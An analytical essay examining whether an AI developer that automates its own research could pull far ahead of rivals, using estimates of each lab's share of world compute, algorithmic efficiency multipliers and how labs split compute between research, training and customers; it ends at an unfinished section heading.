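# Does a limited share of the world's compute cap how far an AI leader that automates its research can pull ahead?

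## The claim that compute limits a leader, and the terms it uses

Compute is the computing capacity, supplied by specialised chips, that developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use to build and run their systems. Chip models differ a good deal in speed, so analysts measure compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the peak speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also need researchers and engineers, and since about 2025 their AI systems have done a growing part of that work.

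In principle this creates a feedback loop. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) splits it into two steps: AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better at research, and the larger workforce then produces better AI systems. The paper concentrates on software (algorithms, data, code) because a developer can put an improved system back to work almost immediately, while better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. It estimates that OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, whereas leading developers now employ thousands. That figure comes from dividing the around 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) that OpenAI can generate in a day by the about 500,000 that AI agents used in a run of up to eight hours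 on a benchmark of research tasks. The estimate assumes that an expert-level system would need no more compute to run than today's systems do, and nobody knows whether that is true.

The leader is the developer whose AI is ahead and has automated most of its research, and a follower is any rival behind it. Each developer's automated researchers improve its next system, and because the leader's are better, a gap of a few months could widen with each round. Dario Amodei wrote in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones.

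People tend to quote that line without its context. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, was writing about countries, with the United States and its allies on one side and China on the other. He called the durable advantage "at least the possibility", and only if China fails to get the millions of chips he thought very capable AI would require. If China did get them, he expected a world with two AI powers. The compounding lead in his essay is therefore over a rival already short of chips, which is weak support for the idea that a company could pull far ahead of competitors who can buy chips as freely as it can.

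The reply to the compounding argument is that automated research needs chips to run the AI researcher, carry out its experiments, and train the resulting model. The leader buys or rents these chips in the same markets as its rivals. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) puts the argument in economic terms, with cognitive labor and compute as the two inputs to AI research. If the inputs are complements, so that a shortage of one limits what the other can do, self-improvement fizzles out when compute runs short, however much labor the AI supplies. If they are substitutes, so that more of one can make up for less of the other, choosing experiments better can make up for running fewer of them.

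Developers accept much of this. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic writes that once AI systems fully build their own successors, the pace of progress will depend entirely on the availability of compute, or on how quickly the systems find more efficient ways to train and run models. Most of the dispute is over which of these will set the pace. Chips are scarce at present. Epoch AI's publications page, *Our latest work*, described demand in November 2026 as still outstripping supply, and Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, thinks the price of compute might be trending up.

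### How much of the research AI already does

Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In September, Campbell (2026) reported the company's newer measure in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. Chan and colleagues describe it as the share of research and development work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, and put it at 1% in March and 26% in August.

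OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. But OpenAI also reports that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention, and that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the agents' output. Researchers each ran more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI's compute had also grown significantly, so the increase can't all be credited to agents.

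In one experiment, Anthropic gave Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Progress was measured on a scale from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of that gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models. The transfer problem illustrates the argument that compute limits a leader, since a finding shown only at small scale needs a large, compute-intensive test before it is worth much.

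Estimates suggest that AI speeds up overall AI progress much less than it speeds up researchers' work. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent said they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* contains a guess that doubling the overall pace of progress would require labor to be about five times as fast. It also quotes a much higher estimate from Anthropic, that a doubling would require roughly ten times the uplift the company had observed.

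Direct estimates of the overall speed-up have risen during the year. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that in August Anthropic said its research was significantly faster with AI, but did not believe it was moving twice as fast. In its *System Card* (2026) for the models it released on 1 September, Anthropic judged them "well below" its human researchers and engineers, and their effect on research in line with existing trends. Testing by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, was consistent with this.

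Then in early November METR published its own assessment. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's estimate of a speed-up inside Anthropic of about 1.9 times, potentially as much as 3 times, from an internal model that the company had not released. Mowshowitz thinks this model is close enough in ability to the new Mythos 5.2 to contradict Anthropic's verdict that Mythos stays under one of its autonomy thresholds. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), the release came within days of METR's report.

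If METR is right, a doubling is a large effect, but it is far short of full automation. In November, Epoch AI tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own staff's work, and none met its standard for an employee. No developer yet fully fits the description of a leader, so the argument is about what would happen if one did.

### What the chips do, and what better algorithms add

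A developer uses its chips for three kinds of work. Experiment compute is for testing research ideas, training compute is for the final run that produces a released model, and inference compute is for running finished models. Inference compute serves both paying customers and automated researchers, so a leader that runs more automated researchers has less left to earn revenue with. By mid-August, the median OpenAI researcher was already using more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, and the heaviest tenth of users used more than $7,000.

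These terms describe how chips are used, and the same chip can move from one use to another. In August OpenAI put its strongest class of model, Astra, under new security restrictions, and the chips allotted to reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) on that class fell by 59.2% within a week. Teams working on other models took over about 85% of the freed chips.

Capability depends on algorithms as well as chips, because better algorithms get more out of each chip. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures how little compute a developer needs to reach a given capability, and it doubles when the compute needed halves. Amodei calls an improvement of this kind a "compute multiplier". A multiplier of 2, for example, cuts the training cost of reaching a given score on a coding task from $10 million to $5 million. He says every leading developer regularly finds small multipliers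 of about 1.2, sometimes finds one of about 2, and very occasionally finds one of about 10. He adds that developers spend the savings on smarter models, so better algorithms have not reduced demand for chips.

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. It lets one compare a developer with many chips and ordinary algorithms to a developer with fewer chips and better ones. Write s for a developer's world compute share, the part of the world's operational AI compute that it uses, whether it owns the chips or rents them. Write W for the world total. The developer's effective compute is then A × s × W. Divide the leader's figure by the follower's and W cancels:

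$$\frac{\text{leader's effective compute}}{\text{follower's effective compute}} = \frac{A_L}{A_F} \times \frac{s_L}{s_F} = M \times \frac{s_L}{s_F}$$

M is the efficiency multiplier, the leader's algorithmic efficiency divided by the follower's.

Suppose the world has 20 million H100-equivalents, of which the leader uses 2 million (10%) and the follower 1 million (5%). Suppose also that the leader can train a model of a given ability with a quarter of the compute the follower would need, so M is 4. The ratio of their effective compute is then 4 × 2 = 8. To match the leader using its own algorithms, the follower would need 8 million chips, or 40% of the world's supply. If it instead learned the leader's methods, the ratio would immediately drop to 2, the ratio of their chips. Doubling the world's stock of chips would not change the ratio of effective compute if shares stayed the same.

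The identity is true by definition, but it treats efficiency as one number. Chan and colleagues point out that more efficient inference lets a developer run more automated researchers, whereas more efficient training gives it more capable ones. They find it unclear how to weigh these effects against each other. A leader could have an M of 10 for training and 2 for inference.

Even so, the identity shows where the reply applies. A limited share of the world's compute directly restrains only the ratio of shares. It can also restrain M, but only by slowing the research that raises M.

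### Speed, gap and power

"Compute limits the leader" can therefore mean several things, and a person can accept one of them while rejecting the others.

The claim may be about the speed of the leader's research. With experiment compute fixed, ten times as many automated researchers might make progress ten times as fast or hardly any faster. Testing the claim requires knowing how easily thinking can replace experiments, which doesn't depend on rivals. The evidence on this is poor. Whitfill and Wu estimated it from data on four developers and got opposite answers from two reasonable models, and Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed.

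The claim may instead be about the size of the gap between leader and follower, which can grow even when the leader's speed is capped. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that software improvements alone double training efficiency about every 4.5 months. Suppose scarce compute holds the leader to twice that pace, close to METR's present estimate for Anthropic, while the follower continues at the ordinary pace. If they start level, the leader's M doubles every 4.5 months and reaches 4 after nine months. This example overstates the leader's advantage, since a real follower would also automate and would pick up some of the leader's methods. Even a leader with no limit on its speed gains little if its discoveries leak within weeks. Testing a claim about the gap therefore requires following both developers over time to see whether M lasts and whether the leader can turn it into a larger share of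 the chips.

The most ambitious version concerns power, and compares the leader with the rest of the world combined. In the invented example, the leader has eight times the effective compute of one follower, but everyone else together uses 90% of the world's chips. If they all matched the follower's efficiency and pooled their compute, the leader would have 4 × 10/90, or about 0.44 times their total effective compute. Its M would have to rise from 4 to more than 9 before it had more effective compute than all of them together, which would take a little over 14 months at the doubling rate just described.

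Whether that is the right bar depends on what it takes to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough that its holder could dominate all rivals. Chan and colleagues think a state could turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for instance in cyberspace. A leader aiming for that might need far less than half of the world's effective compute. They also allow that even generally superhuman AI may not speed up technology much, because physical experiments, supply chains for specialised materials and regulation take time. In that case a leader could pass 9 and still gain little outside its own data centers.

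## How much of the world's compute each developer uses

The invented example gave the leader a tenth of the world's chips, which is about right for the largest real developers. In December 2025 OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million running worldwide. That estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (the former xAI, now part of SpaceX). Only OpenAI has disclosed the size of its fleet over several years, in units of electrical power. Epoch estimates the others from cloud bills, chip sales, a competitor's memo and some acknowledged guesswork.

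### Owners and users

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to who can do the most AI research, though. OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the chips they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company, so it leaves out nearly all the compute these two developers use. Google owns far more chips than it uses for AI research. It rents out many of them, including some to Anthropic, and runs advertising and recommendation systems on others. Its AI lab, DeepMind, probably gets a little under half of Google's chips.

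### Working out who uses what

The world total comes from chip sales. Nvidia reports its AI chip revenue every quarter, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates how that revenue divides among chip models, then uses each model's price to calculate the number sold. It checks the result against Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million chips of its Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell generation. To add up different chips, it converts each into H100-equivalents. Google's TPUv7, one of the chips Google designs for itself, counts as about 2.3. Including the other big chip designers, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put cumulative sales at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

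OpenAI's share of that total is the easiest to estimate. It reported 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts this power into chips by assuming that OpenAI added the same mix that Nvidia was selling a few months earlier, then dividing the added power by what each chip and its server draw. The result depends heavily on how soon new chips reached OpenAI, because on the documentation's figures a gigawatt of Blackwell chips comes to about 1.2 million H100-equivalents and a gigawatt of Hopper chips to about 0.7 million. Converting OpenAI's reported 2025 cloud bill of $16.3 billion into chips at going rental prices gives a similar result, 1.64 million H100-equivalents compared with 1.74 million from power, but the two methods disagree by about a third for the end of 2024.

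The evidence on Anthropic is weaker. Its power figure, 1.4 gigawatts, comes from a memo that OpenAI wrote for its investors, and OpenAI has reasons to play down a competitor. About half of that power probably went to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which deliver roughly a quarter less computing per watt than Anthropic's other chips. Anthropic's estimated computing capacity is therefore 1.19 million H100-equivalents.

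Anthropic's cloud bill points to a smaller fleet. It was 42% of OpenAI's in 2025, while the memo put Anthropic's power at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Scaling OpenAI's fleet by the ratio of the bills would give Anthropic about 730,000 H100-equivalents, which is below the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Some of the difference could be because Anthropic used cheaper chips or because its fleet grew mostly late in the year. The fleet must have had at least 470,000 or so H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, because a single Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held that many.

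For Google DeepMind the calculation runs in the other direction, from the owner down to the lab:

1. Google owned about 4.98 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.
2. About 69% of them were up and running, or 3.42 million.
3. Half of those served Google's cloud business and half served everything else, according to Google's chief financial officer.
4. DeepMind's models took perhaps 35% of the cloud half (mostly business customers using Gemini, Google's family of models) and 57% of the other half.
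5. That makes 46% of the running fleet, or 1.58 million.

The 35% and the 57% are educated guesses, and they account for most of the width of DeepMind's interval. SemiAnalysis, an industry analysis firm, estimates that DeepMind's training alone uses around 40% of Google's compute. Epoch AI finds that hard to reconcile with the even split Google described between cloud and everything else, since the non-cloud half would have to cover all of that training as well as Gemini's consumer users and the advertising systems.

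Meta's number has the same weakness. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, of which perhaps 1.7 million were running, and analysts estimate that its lab gets roughly half of those, with the rest going to the systems that choose posts and advertisements. SpaceXAI's number is the most reliable of the five because nearly all of its compute was on two campuses near Memphis, and SpaceX, now a listed company, has published chip counts for them. The launch post estimated 615,000 for SpaceXAI, and a later run of the same model gives 635,000.

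| Developer | Median, millions of H100-equivalents | 90% interval | Share if 16 million are running | Share if 12 million are running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 11% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 10% | 13% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 7% | 10% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 6% | 8% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 4% | 5% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 38% | 51% |

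### Why the world total is uncertain too

The last two columns differ because a chip that someone has bought may not be working yet. Nvidia books revenue when it delivers chips, sometimes to a company that assembles servers, and the chips then have to reach a data center and be made ready to use. CoreWeave, a cloud company, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and by late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. If the usual delay is one quarter, the chips running at the end of 2025 were those sold by the end of September, about 16 million H100-equivalents. If it is two quarters, the figure is about 12 million, which is 25% lower because the stock is growing so fast.

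A longer delay raises OpenAI's share from 11% to 15%, even though OpenAI has the same number of chips. It also seems to push the five developers' combined share past half of the world's compute, but partly because that figure doesn't account for the longer delay also leaving fewer of Google's and Meta's own chips running. With the longest delays from Epoch AI's model in both calculations, DeepMind falls to about 1.26 million and Meta's lab to about 0.84 million, and the five together have about 47% of the world's compute.

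The best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, and no single one used much more than a seventh. Even the top of DeepMind's interval is 16% of 16 million. The rest of the world's AI compute runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' language models, open-weight models (whose files anyone can download and run), and AI for images, robotics and biology. Epoch AI doesn't attempt a full breakdown.

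The estimated differences between developers are also small. By the medians, OpenAI had about 1.1 times DeepMind's compute and about 1.5 times Anthropic's. The intervals for OpenAI and DeepMind overlap so much that DeepMind may well have had more. In the identity from the previous section, these ratios are all that chips contribute to the gap between a leader and its closest rivals. If one of these companies had been eight times ahead of another in effective compute, nearly all of that lead would have had to come from M.

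### Late 2026

The user estimates in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* were last updated on 9 September 2026, but they stop at December 2025. There is no comparable estimate for the end of 2026, though spending gives a rough idea. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has testified that its compute budget for 2026 is $50 billion, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter alone, and that spending is growing 4x a year, compared with 3x for OpenAI. Some outside forecasters expect each company to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of the year.

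In May, Epoch AI inferred from this kind of evidence that the two companies' compute would grow roughly fourfold for another year. The world's capacity grew by a factor of 2.6 in the latest year measured, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If both rates held for a year from December 2025, OpenAI would have about 7 million of the world's roughly 42 million H100-equivalents, or 17%, and Anthropic would have about 11%. These shares are extrapolated from estimates and could easily be wrong. If higher rental prices meant that OpenAI's tripled budget bought only three times the compute, its share would be about 13%, only slightly higher than a year earlier.

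SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents on its two campuses by mid-2026, but it was renting some of them to Anthropic, leaving around 1.1 million for its own lab.

### The United States, China and everyone else

All five developers are American, and most of the chips are in the United States too. Epoch AI used customs records to trace where AI chips went after leaving the factory. Its *AI chips* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, which leaves about 18% for all other countries.

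*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an older count based on individual supercomputers instead of trade, put the United States at about 75% of the computing performance in its dataset and China at about 15%. The US share is similar to the trade-based estimate, and the Chinese share is higher. Both counts probably miss some of China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026), who drew on Epoch's data, treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems and China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

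If China's 10% share also applied to the chips running at the end of 2025, the whole country had about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, slightly fewer than OpenAI alone was using. Smuggled chips add to that total. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, a gap Epoch AI considers consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At $25,000 per H100, $3 billion would buy about 120,000, under 1% of the world's stock. Chinese companies can also legally rent computing in data centers abroad, with some restrictions, and Epoch AI's smuggling estimates don't include this.

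China's own chip production probably won't raise its share of the world's compute much soon. Huawei's chips overtook Nvidia's as China's main source of compute on paper. Its data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents, 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data center in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects 141,000 there by early 2028. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips depend on. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it can get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia. A change in American export policy could raise China's share more. Nvidia was preparing to sell its H200 chip in China when Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* came out.

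### How long a share can keep growing

The top developers use less than half of the world's compute, so they can grow faster than the chip industry by taking a larger share of the total. OpenAI has been doing this. Its compute more than quadrupled in 2025, while the world's roughly tripled.

Epoch AI works out how long this could last with a deliberately simple example. Suppose two companies together use 20% of the world's compute, and theirs grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share then grows by a third each year, and after t years it is

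$$s(t) = 0.20 \times \left(\frac{4}{3}\right)^{t}$$

The share reaches 40% after about two and a half years and a little over 80% after five. Within another year the formula gives a share above 100%, so it must fail before then.

The result is very sensitive to the growth rates. If the world's compute grows 2.6x a year, as in the latest measurement, and the two companies' compute keeps growing 4x, their share doubles in about a year and a half and reaches 80% in a little over three. If theirs grows 3x, doubling takes almost five years. Recent evidence doesn't settle which rate is closer to the truth, since Anthropic's spending is growing at the faster rate and OpenAI's at the slower one.

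Growth in a developer's share of the world's compute would also slow well before it reached 80%. Cloud companies have already committed much of the remaining compute to other customers under long contracts. Meta and Google earn a great deal from the advertising and recommendation systems that run on their chips, so they would want a high price to give those chips up.

A single leader would take longer to reach half of the world's compute. Starting from OpenAI's 11%, a company whose share grew by a third each year would need a little over five years. In the previous section's example, the leader's efficiency multiplier doubled every 4.5 months. Even if that rate is optimistic, the leader's share of chips would barely change while its software lead compounded, unless it acquired chips much faster than anyone has so far.

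### What growth costs once the share stops rising

A developer's compute grows by the growth factor of its share multiplied by the growth factor of the world's stock. In the simple example, the developer's share grows by a factor of 4/3 and the world's stock triples, so the developer's compute quadruples. Once its share can't rise any further, its compute grows only as fast as the world's stock. To keep quadrupling every year after that, the world's stock would have to quadruple too, so each year the industry would have to install three times as much compute as was already running.

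AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. At that rate, spending would have to roughly triple annually to buy four times as much compute. Less spending growth was needed in 2025, when the world's compute tripled while capital spending at the largest cloud companies rose by about 70%. Epoch AI concludes that spending would have to more than double every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Doubling from there gives $8 trillion in 2030, roughly 7% of the world economy's current annual output. Epoch AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. That could happen, but a company hoping to get so far ahead of its rivals would need the growth to come first, and the growth would take time to turn into factories and power stations.

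A one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Broadcom, which makes custom AI chips, has partnered with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to provide over 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reported that the first $35 billion, for one gigawatt for Anthropic, closed in June. At that price, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, more than seventeen times what Anthropic now spends on compute per year.

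Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded from Anthropic's case that money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, which are paying for most of the construction, was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

There are some signs that growth in compute is slowing. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, down from roughly 6x in 2023. Epoch AI sees hints of a further slowdown but can't statistically distinguish it from a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Even if spending went flat, the stock of compute would keep growing for years as new chips arrived and replaced slower ones. Developers would still train better models, but with less help from extra compute than they have had.

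### What the shares leave out

H100-equivalents measure only a chip's peak speed, but its usefulness also depends on its memory, how fast it exchanges data with other chips, and how reliable its software is. Epoch AI considers the conversion most accurate for training, which arithmetic speed usually limits, and less accurate for running trained models, such as automated researchers. Over the year in which the world's compute grew 2.6-fold, its capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, according to an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips. A leader with the newest chips could therefore run a larger share of the world's automated researchers than its share of H100-equivalents suggests.

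The totals count a million chips with fast connections on one campus the same as a million spread over dozens of rented sites, though the first are much better for training a single large model. They also count available chips as in use even when they are idle. They leave out the machines on which Microsoft runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, which might add up to 25% to OpenAI's figure. Excluding them is probably right for a research race, because OpenAI couldn't move those machines to research.

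The estimates have changed a lot with better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, new assumptions in January 2026 raised the compute attributed to Google's chips by 36%, and a disclosure from Amazon in March cut the estimated number of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million. Errors of that size could change the order of the developers in the table, but would be unlikely to turn an 11% share into a 40% one.

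Secret capacity is hard to rule out because the figures depend heavily on what companies disclose, and Epoch AI says it knows little about Microsoft's and Amazon's internal AI efforts. Buying chips secretly is harder than using them secretly, because a few companies design most of them and the largest publish their revenue. But Epoch AI can't assign a significant minority of the world's compute to any named owner. That unassigned compute could include a fleet of a million H100-equivalents without outsiders noticing. Such a fleet would be about 6% of the compute running at the end of 2025, as much as Meta's lab had.

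## How a developer divides its compute between research, training and customers

Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between serving customers and research and development (R&D). That would leave about 870,000 of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents for R&D, or 5 to 6% of the world's compute, compared with 11% for OpenAI as a whole. Epoch AI also cites projected R&D compute spending of about $9 billion for 2025, which is 55% of OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill that year.

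A developer's share of the world's compute is therefore larger than the share it uses for research. OpenAI's share of world compute also understates its position relative to other developers doing similar research, because most of the world's AI chips are used for other work. If each of the five big developers had put half its compute into R&D, OpenAI would have had about 28% of their combined R&D compute.

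The split also varies between developers, so total compute can be a misleading guide to research compute. Anthropic had about two-thirds of OpenAI's total compute at the end of 2025. But Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on serving customers, which puts R&D's share at about 60%. Applying that share to its fleet gives 720,000 H100-equivalents, more than four-fifths of OpenAI's research compute. The Anthropic figures come from press reports of its accounts, and Epoch AI calls them somewhat speculative.

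Serving customers can take up a growing share of a developer's compute as its products become popular. In 2024 OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute and $1.8 billion on serving customers, so nearly three-quarters of the total went to R&D. In 2025 its R&D spending almost doubled, but R&D's share fell to about half.

### Most research compute goes to experiments

Final training runs took about 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found that the share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese developers. The rest of the spending goes to experiments at various scales, generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never release.

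The OpenAI estimate starts from documents the company showed investors in September 2024. They listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years" in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes actual research spending $2 billion and total R&D compute $5 billion. If OpenAI had spread the cost over three years, the total would be $6 billion and final runs' share of it would fall to 8%.

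Epoch AI estimated the cost of each model's final run separately. For GPT-4.5, the biggest, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Values near the middle of those ranges (60,000 chips, 120 days, $2) give about $350 million, most of the $480 million total. The figures are also inexact because the investor documents included projections for the last quarter of 2024.

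MiniMax and Z.ai both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish their R&D compute spending. MiniMax spent $141 million in the year to September 2025, and Z.ai spent $216 million in the year to June 2025. Denain and Wu matched each total to the models that the company released over a year-long window starting one quarter later. They then converted the computation used to train each model, counted in arithmetic operations, into dollars:

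$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak operations per second} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations takes about 11 million chip-hours on chips with a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 25% utilisation, which costs about $22 million at $2 per chip-hour. Denain and Wu drew utilisation and price at random 50,000 times to see how much their estimate could vary. For reinforcement learning, their article gives a utilisation range of 5 to 20%, but its appendix gives 1 to 10%, which would raise the estimated cost of the final runs.

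MiniMax's higher share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax didn't disclose enough to pin down the model's training cost, which Denain and Wu estimate at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share drops to about 12%, but that is too low because the R&D total still includes the Hailuo experiments. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high because its published figure covers rented computing but not research on its own machines.

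All three percentages are shares of spending. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs do, because researchers leave chips idle between runs and jobs fail. If final runs kept chips twice as busy as everything else, 10% of the spending would give them about 18% of the computation.

Most of the money goes on finding out what works, which matters for the gap between a leader and its followers because a follower can skip much of the search by learning the answers from papers, rumours or the leader's own models. Denain and Wu reasoned that followers should therefore spend a larger part of their R&D compute on final runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai doesn't fit, since the share it spends on final runs is close to OpenAI's. The comparison covers only three companies and has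 wide error bars, so it can't settle the question.

### Taking chips away from customers

A leader could move the chips that serve its customers into research. If customers use a fraction c of its compute, serving nobody would multiply its R&D compute by

$$\frac{1}{1-c}$$

A leader that splits its compute evenly between R&D and customers can at most double its R&D compute by dropping its customers. A developer with few customers would gain much less. Z.ai spent $183 million on R&D compute in the first half of 2025 and $9 million on running models for customers, so moving the customer compute to R&D would have added only 5%.

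A developer that moves compute from customers to research gives up the revenue that compute would have earned. In 2025 Anthropic could have raised its R&D compute by a factor of about 1.7, from $4.1 billion to $6.8 billion, by serving no customers. It would have given up $4.5 billion of sales, and its loss for the year would have grown from $5.2 billion to $9.7 billion. Each dollar of compute it spent on customers brought in about $1.67, so customers were helping to pay for the research.

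A developer can increase its research compute by serving fewer customers, but it can reassign the same compute only once. Doubling research compute this way equals about six months of ordinary growth at the rate OpenAI's compute grew in 2025. Afterwards, research compute can grow only as fast as the developer's total compute, and the developer has less income to pay for that growth.

Suppose two developers each have 100 units of compute. The first keeps half for customers and triples its compute every year, so its research compute goes from 50 to 150 to 450 units over two years. The second drops its customers, and its growth falls to 1.5x a year because it has to rely on investors. Its research compute goes from 100 to 150 to 225 units, so its lead is gone after one year, and after two it has half as much as the first. Investors who expected the second developer to win might fund faster growth.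 Dropping customers could also still make sense if the first year were decisive.

A rival with the same split could make the same change, which would restore the old ratio between them. If it didn't, the leader's lead in effective research compute would double, as it would with one doubling of M. M can double repeatedly, and at the rate in the earlier example it does so every 4.5 months.

More efficient software can free some of the chips that serve customers without losing any customers. OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the core code that runs OpenAI's models, and that this and wider improvements to the code cut the cost of serving them by 20%. If customers use half of the compute and R&D uses the other half, a 20% saving frees a tenth of the total, which raises R&D compute by a fifth. A developer can free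 more chips with each further improvement, whereas it can drop the same customers only once. But OpenAI says demand for its models is growing faster than its capacity, so new customers may well take the chips that each saving frees.

### AI researchers as a fourth use

Developers now use chips to run AI models as researchers, as well as for experiments, final training runs and customers. OpenAI reported in *GPT‑5.6* (2026), its July launch post for the model, that the share of its research compute going to "internal coding inference", meaning AI models writing code for its own staff, had grown 100-fold in six months.

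OpenAI didn't give the starting share, so the 100-fold increase is hard to interpret. The share must have started at 1% or less, because it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%. Over the same six months, the number of tokens that agents used inside the company rose only about 22-fold. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference, though larger models would account for some of it. It adds that neither number measures research progress on its own.

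Use has kept rising since then. OpenAI reports that the median researcher used $2,400 of inference a day in October, at the prices it charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. The average was at least $3,260, since the top tenth used $23,000 or more each and the next 40% at least $2,400. If 1,000 researchers used that much, the total would be about $1 billion a year. That is roughly 4% of OpenAI's R&D compute spending for 2026, assuming half of its $50 billion budget goes to R&D. The headcount is invented, and OpenAI's own costs are presumably below its list prices, but a few percent is plausible.

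According to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about once a month. Five more doublings would take it from 4% of the R&D budget to more than the whole budget, so OpenAI will have to slow the growth, run its agents on less compute, or give up a large part of its experiments.

Outsiders can't properly check how a developer divides its compute. Chan and colleagues say that estimating the returns to research effort requires data on how companies divide R&D spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. They want governments to consider requiring developers to report this data.

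### How many researchers the chips could run

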